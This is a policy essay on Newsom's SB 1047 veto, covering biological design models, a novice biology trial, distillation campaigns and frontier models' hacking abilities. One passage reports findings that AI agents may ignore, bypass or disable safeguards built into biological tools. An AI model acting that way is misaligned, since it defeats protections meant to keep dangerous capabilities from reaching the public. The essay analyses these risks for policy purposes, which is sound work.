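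On the most favorable reading of the veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by their scale rather than their danger. A law that covered every dangerous model and no harmless one would include some small models that SB 1047 left out and exempt some large ones that it covered. Newsom's own framing supports this reading. He described the key question as whether to regulate by cost and computation or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". If that is what he meant, raising or lowering the bill's thresholds would not have met his objection.

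But SB 1047 used a model's size to decide whether its developer had to investigate it, and its risk to decide whether the developer could release it. A large model that proved harmless could have been released. The bill did not require developers to investigate small models. Nobody can reliably tell dangerous small models from harmless ones without some examination, so a law based purely on risk would probably have to impose duties on startups and university laboratories, which the $100 million threshold had largely spared. Those duties would conflict with Newsom's other aim of protecting innovation.

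Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", even though he had just faulted the bill for leaving small models out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line critique of the veto message, took this as a sign that the two were "very much not on the same page".

Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A large model might only answer customer-service questions, for example, while a small one helps to run an electrical grid. However, the bill regulated developers rather than uses, so a shop that used a covered model on its help page would have had no duties under it.

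The setting in which a system is used is also a poor guide to the harms the bill addressed. Privacy and discrimination risks depend heavily on whether a system reads medical records or decides who gets a loan. But someone planning a biological attack may need only an ordinary chat window, which a list of high-risk environments is unlikely to include. Mowshowitz adds that people can quickly put a sufficiently general model to any use.

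Newsom was still partly right. A company training a very large model only to forecast the weather would have had to write a protocol and build a shutdown capability, even if the danger was remote. Earlier drafts included a limited duty exemption that such a company could have used to avoid these requirements. The final bill eased the burden slightly by requiring security appropriate "in light of the risks" of the developer's model.

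### Evidence and the pace of change

Newsom objected that the bill did not draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He presumably meant a study of how AI's abilities are developing and what risks follow. On the day of the veto, his office announced that three experts would help the state produce one: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The California Governor's Office (2025) reported that their work later contributed to SB 53.

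In the announcement, the subject of the analysis was "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". That is an odd choice, because SB 1047 already covered frontier models and the veto message had warned about smaller, specialized ones.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped write it, which is an appeal to authority. He gave a better answer to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. He said that people are trying to cause these harms today and that the question is whether AI will make it easier for them, though this leaves open how much easier it would be.

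In *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column broadly sympathetic to the veto, the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson wants "empirical evidence of actual or imminent harms, not conjecture" before a state acts, and points out that scientists disagree about the risks. Newsom could not consistently demand that much. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, so he had to count things like test results, near misses and forecasts as evidence. SB 1047 would have produced some of this evidence by requiring developers to keep test records and report safety incidents.

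Newsom's warning about small models was also a forecast, since he wrote that they "may emerge" as dangerous. A defender of the veto could reasonably reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to impose duties, but by that standard a forecast about small models would not be enough to justify regulating them either.

The bill partly met the demand to keep pace with the technology. Its yearly updates to the compute thresholds could have kept up with the growth of large models. But the updates could not change the $100 million cost threshold, so they could not have extended the bill to cheaper models if the danger shifted to those. If Newsom's premise about small models is correct, the yearly updates do not resolve his objection.

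Other parts of the bill could have adapted without any change to the thresholds. What counts as reasonable care changes as knowledge improves. Section 22603(i) required developers to consider guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the state's audit rules and guidance had to be consistent with the institute's. Newsom cited the institute as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted, but did not mention that the bill relied on it.

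### What Newsom accepted and did not criticize

Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed that the state had to act before a catastrophe, and he called for "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Unlike OpenAI, he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

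Mowshowitz found all this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan of their own choosing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more diplomatic in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Clark welcomed Newsom's interest in finding the right rules and said a thriving AI industry requires such plans, with some way of checking that developers follow them.

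In the veto message, Newsom did not criticize the timing of the duties or the shutdown requirement, though opponents had attacked both. Samuelson reports that Zoe Lofgren, for example, had told Newsom in a letter that a "kill switch" rule would undermine the development of open models. Newsom also made no specific complaint about the audits, the checks on cloud customers or the standard of reasonable care. This doesn't mean he approved of them, and he may have had some of them in mind when he wrote of "stringent standards". But opponents of duties before training cannot cite the veto message as support for their view.

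The governor wanted to judge systems by where they are deployed. Although he did not say so, a law that based its duties on deployment could hardly impose them before training began. At that point, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use and what it will cost, but often does not know who will use it or for what.

### The remarks of 17 September

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill on stage with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. Lazzaro quotes him as worrying about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also said of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don’t want to lose that", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".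 He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes him as adding, "I can’t solve for everything. What can we solve for?"

These remarks all suggest that the bill did too much. Neither Lazzaro nor Bloomberg reported any complaint that it left out small models, which became the main objection in the veto message. It is also odd to say that one cannot solve for everything and then reject a bill partly because it covered too little.

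Mowshowitz concluded that Newsom's stated reason was not the real one. He thought a lower threshold, or none, would have made Newsom less likely to sign. The later SB 53 gives this view some support because it also excluded models below a compute threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

He was less careful about Newsom's "chilling effect" argument, which he described as a worry about "the little guy". Newsom had named the open source community, which includes large companies such as Meta. The bill might well have covered Meta's future models. In any case, doubts about Newsom's sincerity do not show that his objections were wrong.

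Mowshowitz also used share prices to test the worry about innovation. On the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, but he found no substantial movement in technology shares that day or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected the bill to slow AI down, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia should have risen when the bill's chances fell. This is useful evidence against heavy losses for big companies, though news about a possible disruption to chip materials complicated the test after the veto. It is much weaker evidence about startups and volunteers who adapt open models, because they have no share price.

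### Reported lobbying

News organizations reported pressure on Newsom from several sides, but their reports do not establish why he vetoed the bill. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described "an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry" to defeat it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state government in the first half of 2024. That spending also covered dozens of other policies, and the period ended two months before the legislature passed SB 1047.

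The same article reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against an attempt to recall him. Supporters lobbied him too, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter urging him to approve the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported on the day of the veto.

Newsom told the paper that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. His aides denied that he was too slow to regulate. His office pointed to laws he had backed to protect children online, including a 2024 limit on "addictive feeds" that a technology trade group had opposed.

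### Defenses of the veto

In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey (2024) defended the veto for reasons similar to Newsom's. He argued that lawmakers should target high-risk applications rather than a general-purpose technology, and compared the bill's liability rules to penalizing carmakers for accidents. He also argued that slowing AI down harms people by delaying new drugs and treatments for rare diseases.

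The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, since American courts do hold carmakers liable for accidents caused by defective design. The point about delay is better, because a rule that slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe could do more harm than good if it delayed enough valuable research. But Bailey did not estimate how much delay SB 1047 would have caused, and a developer could have done much of the required preparation while planning its training run.

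In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the policy analyst Dean Ball called Newsom "wise" to veto the bill. He gave a reason that Newsom did not, which was that the bill tried to do too much at once. Ball thought that only the liability rules, among its major provisions, had received much public debate. This objection is stronger than the one about false security, because rules that few people have examined are more likely to have drawbacks that nobody has noticed.

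Ball also warned against regulating particular uses of AI, the alternative Newsom seemed to favor. He argued that lawmakers tend to expand their definitions of "high stakes" uses until they cover most of the economy, just as "critical infrastructure" has come to include casinos and ballparks. California already required businesses seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI, and Ball feared similar paperwork for everyone else. Mowshowitz, who opposed the veto, shared this concern. Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on matters such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency.

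## Can a smaller, specialized model be as dangerous as a large one?

In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones SB 1047 covered. Two kinds of model could fit this warning. Some are trained from scratch for one job, such as designing proteins. Others are general models that got much of their ability from a larger model through fine-tuning or distillation. A law on large models does not cover a small protein model built from scratch, but it might limit the abilities that a small general model can get from a larger one.

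A model's danger depends on how much it adds to what people can already do and on who can use it. A tool that gives a few hundred specialists a new ability could be dangerous, and so could a chatbot that gives millions of amateurs an ability that others already have, so size alone doesn't determine how dangerous a model is.

### Biological design models

Biology is the natural test case for models built from scratch, because the 2023 federal order had already set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. A biological design model learns from protein or DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Scientists write these sequences as strings of letters, so the model can train by filling in hidden letters or predicting the next one. It can then estimate what a change to a sequence would do, or propose a new sequence with properties the user wants. Researchers use such models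 to look for drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes.

The protein model ESM3, one of the largest biological models, came out in June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Biohub's page *ESM3* lists 98 billion parameters and just over 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which the developers believed was the most ever used on a biological model. That is about 1% of the bill's compute threshold. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, the run would cost about $1.9 million.

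Evo 2 works with DNA from every branch of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) reports that the model can predict which variants of a human gene linked to breast cancer are harmful, although nobody trained it for that task. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4.2 million on the same H100s. Anyone can download the weights, the code and the training data.

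Such models would not soon grow large enough to fall under the bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the training compute of leading protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, starting from Evo 2's first release in February 2025, training compute would reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2028. Epoch's range of uncertainty, from twofold to sixfold a year, puts the date between 2027 and 2030. Models that predict a single property, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, use roughly a tenth as much compute, and their compute has grown only 2.2-fold a year. Newsom was therefore right that the bill would have missed these models, and by a wide margin.

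### What the assessments found

RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (should be examined case by case), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Several of the Red tools can predict changes that might help a dangerous virus escape immunity.

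This is the best evidence for Newsom's premise. Specialists assessed small models one by one and found that nearly a quarter of them deserved serious concern. But the index rates a tool's potential for misuse. It does not estimate how likely an attack is or rank the tools against general models, so it cannot show that any of them is "equally" dangerous. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides from RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) treats design tools as a different threat from language models rather than a greater or lesser one.

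Villalobos and Atanasov expanded Epoch AI's database to more than 360 biological models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards against misuse, though the most capable models tended to have more. Evo 2 is one of the exceptions, because its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But its weights are public, so other people can weaken that protection by fine-tuning the model on the omitted data. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's researchers worry more about open tools and data from universities than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Restricting access to the open ones could slow medical research.

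The tools also have limits. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey of the field for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes steady, incremental progress without any fundamental shift. It reports that small, purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on particular tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be. But biological models did poorly on cases unlike their training data and on predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. That should reduce alarm about the Red tools, since a tool that can be used to make a worrying prediction may not make it reliably.

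Even a good design is only a string of letters until somebody makes and tests it. According to Teran, the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can carry out is a significant constraint. Automation is narrowing this gap in places. For example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. But most automated laboratories can only repeat fixed procedures. Some experts Teran consulted expect that within two to five years, systems will design, test and retrain in a continuous cycle, which could remove much of the need for laboratory skill.

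Specialized models can also be large. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a frontier model built for biology and drug discovery, to approved partners only. Teran reports that it outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven laboratory-related tasks. If developers as large as OpenAI come to make the best specialized models, a law aimed at large developers would cover more of the risk from specialized models than Newsom's wording implies.

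### A trial with 153 novices

Large language models raise the opposite worry, that they will help people who know little biology do what only trained people could do before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

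For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that simulated making a virus, using a harmless one. They had safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The judges did not know which group had produced which results.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a 25% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

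The main result offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected success rates of around 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case, since models and users' skill with them keep improving. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in two months. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

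The trial did not test specialized design models against general ones, so it does little to support Newsom's argument, even though a small model would need to add little to be as dangerous as a large one that adds little. The trial's lesson about practical skill applies at least as strongly to specialized tools, because a beginner who cannot keep cells alive has no use for a better protein design.

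Newer general models do better on the computer-based parts of the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on a range of such tasks relevant to biosecurity with biologists who had doctorates and at least two years of coding experience. According to SecureBio's summary in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the leading models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that needed creativity, and the models could not yet automate the whole process. These results do not overturn the trial, because they concern computer work, but they make it a poor guide to what a trained person could do with a model from late 2026.

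### Small tools and large agents

General AI models and specialized biological tools increasingly work together. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that the specialized tools have so far been hard for outsiders to use because users have to know which tool suits the job, prepare the data in the right form, often write their own programs, and interpret technical output. A general AI agent can do some of this for them. In tests in June 2026, RAND found that agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

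On this account, a specialized tool can do something the general model can't, and the general model provides the expertise that most of the tool's users lack. The Forum argues that testing either one alone could miss what they can do together. Its concern is more credible because its own members' products help create the risk, but it offers little evidence so far that anyone has gotten dangerous results this way.

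The combination also affects where safeguards would work. According to the Forum, recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into an individual tool, and agents may be able to rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. Rules for small biological models would therefore be easier to evade if nobody controlled the agents. Controlling only the agents would also leave gaps. Even if the most capable agents refuse dangerous biological work, an expert can still run an open design tool by hand, and other users can turn to an agent with open weights and no working safeguards.

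SB 1047 could have reduced some of the risk from specialized models even though it did not cover them. A general model that operates a hazardous design tool could be materially enabling a critical harm, so a careful developer would have had to test its model with such tools. The bill could not have addressed the risk from a skilled biologist who used the design tool without a general model.

### How a small model inherits ability

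Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a more capable one, the teacher. When the teacher belongs to another company, the process usually goes like this:

1. The developer starts with a student that already has a basic command of language.
2. It writes a large number of questions or tasks that exercise the skills it wants, and sends them to the teacher.
3. It collects the teacher's answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it, and discards those that fail a check, such as computer code that does not run.
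4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, shifting the weights as in any other training.

The student learns from the teacher's worked examples without receiving its weights. The teacher's developer spent heavily to make those examples possible, but learning from them costs much less than discovering the same skills through trial and error. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of answers would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,700 of H100 time at the October price. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $75,000. Neither figure includes the much larger cost of creating the student, but anyone can start from a free model with open weights.

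Fine-tuning passes on ability more directly because it starts with a copy of the original model's weights. The fine-tuned copy is about as large as the original, even though the extra training is small, so it fits Newsom's description of a "smaller" model only if the original was small too.

SB 1047 treated fine-tuning and distillation differently. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model could have been a covered model derivative, though the $10 million condition left this in doubt. A distilled student model would not have been a derivative, because the definition included only copies and a student has its own weights. Its developer would have had duties only if the student itself passed the compute and cost thresholds.

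### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, they said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

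The agencies said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and had shortened their development times and cut their costs. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. Even if they are right, including that cost would not have brought the model under SB 1047, because the bill's cost threshold did not count data.

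Just Security, a law and policy site, describes disclosures by American developers from February 2026, including one of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could easily produce, so a company checking accounts one at a time would struggle to notice the fraud.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but they date R1 to early 2025, and both American models came out that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Several companies reported the practice independently, so the general finding does not depend on these details, but the lists of particular models deserve some caution.

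The advisory partly supports Newsom. It shows that a developer can acquire an ability for less money than it takes to invent it, which is a serious problem for a law that uses cost to identify dangerous models. But the student models it describes are general models from some of China's leading AI companies, not small or specialized ones. The abilities it lists are mostly commercial, such as legal writing, customer service, software engineering and mathematics. The agencies did not report that anyone had distilled an ability to make weapons. The closest ability on the list is software engineering, which overlaps with hacking.

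In an April 2026 memo reported by Lokmat Times, the White House conceded that distilled models might not fully match the originals, even if they appeared competitive on some benchmarks, and that they might lack the originals' safeguards. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, doubts that their abilities will last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. The missing safeguards matter more for catastrophic risk than the lost ability, because a distilled model with 80% of the original's skill and none of its refusals could be more dangerous than the original in the wrong hands.

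### Would rules on the teacher have helped?

If small models inherit dangerous abilities from large ones, controlling the large ones is one way to protect the public. SB 1047 would have done this in several indirect ways.

SB 1047's most effective provision would have been its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, because nobody outside the company can distill a model they cannot query. Anthropic took a similar step voluntarily in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected organizations. But Teran notes reports of unauthorized access within days, and withholding one model helps only until another developer releases a comparable one.

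A court could well have applied the bill's security duty to thousands of fraudulent accounts. Reasonable care might have come to include the kinds of precautions the agencies recommend, such as watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

Item (E) of the safety and security protocol, on the use of a covered model to modify other AI models, came closest to naming distillation. Training a student model on a covered model's answers arguably fits that description. If so, a developer would have had to consider, before it began training, how its model's answers might be used to train other models.

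None of this would have stopped distillation completely. Refusals can keep a teacher's most hazardous answers out of the student's training data, but a distiller can still ask harmless questions about programming or scientific reasoning and use the answers to train a student whose general skills are later used for harm. If the teacher has open weights, its developer cannot see the questions. Developers also wouldn't want to treat every case as an attack, because distillation is an ordinary way to make models smaller and cheaper. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defends that use while condemning covert copying.

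The indirect protection is therefore partial, and strongest for abilities that only a closed model has. It still protects more than California could have by regulating the student models, because the six companies in the advisory are in China and the state attorney general would have had little power over them. Most of the teacher models belonged to companies in California.

### Hacking

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from hacking, where general frontier models produced the recent jump in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen tests and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general model, was about three months ahead.

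Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software, for example by finding the input that lets an attacker run their own program. An attack also requires finding a weakness first, and Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in that skill. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to roughly 2.5 times the 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.5 times in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined.

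The argument that small models can be as dangerous as large ones is also strongest here. Epoch mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If that holds widely, an attacker could run many cheap models in parallel. However, finding a flaw among millions of lines of code is harder than recognizing it, and turning it into a working attack is harder still.

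The difference grows when a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Such an attack requires planning, programming, reading unfamiliar systems and recovering from mistakes. A model trained for only one of these skills would be useful as a component, but it could not run the whole attack.

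These results show that breadth, which has so far come mainly from large developers' general models, matters a great deal in hacking. They do not prove that SB 1047's threshold was in the right place, because a "frontier" model is not necessarily one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Where the premise holds

The evidence for Newsom's premise is strongest for biological design models used by experts. These models already exist and cost a few million dollars to train, and independent assessors consider some of them a high concern. A skilled group with a laboratory might gain more from one of them than from a chatbot that mostly repeats what its members already know. It is still unknown whether that gain is large enough to make mass casualties likely, so Newsom's phrase "may emerge" is as fair a description now as it was in 2024.

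General models are the greater concern when the user lacks such skills, even though the trial found little benefit from the 2025 generation. General models can explain, correct mistakes and increasingly operate other software, whereas a beginner cannot use a protein model's output. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both judged that their newest models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help with novel weapons of catastrophic scale.

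Large general models are also more dangerous than specialized ones in hacking and in the bill's category of harm by a model acting with limited human oversight. A protein model cannot break into a power company or copy itself. A small general model might be an exception if it has inherited these abilities from a larger one, and the advisory makes that a reasonable concern. But much of its danger would then come from the larger model, so it is a weak reason to leave the larger model unregulated.

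## Do compute and cost still identify the most capable models?

The drafters of SB 1047 expected the most capable general models to be those trained with the most compute. This was broadly true in 2024 but has since become much less reliable. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

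### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve:

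loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05.

Ten times as much compute therefore reduced the loss by about 11%, provided the developer chose a suitable model size for that amount of compute. Models with lower loss were also better at translation, programming and exam questions. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because of this link with benchmark results.

Compute was also a better measure than the number of parameters. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, so a law based on parameters would have singled out the weaker model. The experiment also showed a weakness of compute as a measure, because Chinchilla was more capable than Gopher with about the same amount.

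### The debate in 2024

Heim and Koessler defended compute as the best available first filter. They argued that it correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They accepted that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. They thought crossing a threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should inform the choice of precautions.

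SB 1047 followed this approach for release, but it imposed the same pre-training duties on every developer above the thresholds. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports a reporting rule like the one in the 2023 executive order more directly than it supports SB 1047. The difference is smaller than it looks, because nobody can test a model before it exists and the bill let developers match their security to the risks.

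Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, took the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She expected the compute thresholds of the time to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all make a model more capable without a larger initial training run.

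Hooker's evidence included small models that outperformed much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, beat Falcon 180B, which came out in September 2023 and has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual rule of thumb, Falcon's training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about five times Llama's 7.2 × 10^23. The example is therefore stronger evidence against parameter counts than against compute as a measure of capability, though a fivefold reduction in compute within eight months is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

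The two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Heim and Koessler wrote that compute was "currently" the most suitable measure, and wanted regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the link between compute and capability would stay stable long enough to be useful in law.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

An early test came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released a general language model called V3 in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion of them are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count in the rule of thumb, which gives

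6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3% of SB 1047's compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model released five months earlier, had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly twelve times as much as V3. V3 beat Llama on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It calculated this from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained from V3's weights to reason through problems at length. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of R1 at $294,000, which brings the total for both models to less than $6 million.

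These figures leave out most of the cost of developing such a model. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data from its figure, which also omits salaries and the price of buying the chips. A new company with $6 million therefore could not have expected to produce V3. The agencies behind the September 2026 advisory would also add the cost of distilled data.

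SB 1047's cost threshold would have left out the same costs. DeepSeek's figure was therefore misleading as an account of what V3 cost to develop, but close to what the bill would have counted. If a California company had trained the same model in the same way, its training run would have cost about 6% of the $100 million threshold, no matter how much the company had already spent on research.

DeepSeek's case did not yet show that the thresholds would miss the most capable models. The company was catching up with American companies that had already shown what was possible, and a follower can usually reach a given level of capability more cheaply than the first developer did.

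### Sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this kind of saving accumulates. They first had to put models from different years on one scale, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

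With capability on a single scale, the next step is to see how much compute a given level of it requires at different dates. Ho and colleagues put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the compute needed for the same ability after *t* years is

10^26 ÷ 6^*t*.

After two years, that is 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The table also gives the cost on H100s, with rent fixed at the October 2026 transaction price so that only efficiency changes.

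| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Cost at $2.74 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $190 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $32 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.3 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.9 million |

A slower rate leads to the same conclusion a little later. In an earlier study, from 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls eightfold in two years, to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still far below SB 1047's threshold, and the compute would cost about $24 million.

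A model trained with much more compute than the threshold keeps its lead longer, but not for very long. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, another developer could match Grok-3 with 10^26 FLOP after about ten months. At the slower rate, it would take about a year and a half.

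### What the average hides

The sixfold figure describes general ability, but SB 1047 dealt with particular dangerous skills. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. They found that some Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one involving images. The compute needed for skilled hacking or virology could likewise fall faster or more slowly than the average.

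Many improvements also work better in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A saving measured in the largest runs may therefore be smaller for a developer with a small budget. The lower rows of the table are less certain than the upper ones because the last row assumes that gains found at 10^26 FLOP still apply to a run less than a hundredth of that size.

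The rate of efficiency improvement may also have changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. OpenAI had measured log-perplexity, a form of loss, on a fixed sample of its own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger runs and better methods can both reduce loss, so these numbers do not show that efficiency improved seven times as fast, but they are a good reason not to assume that an average from 2025 still holds.

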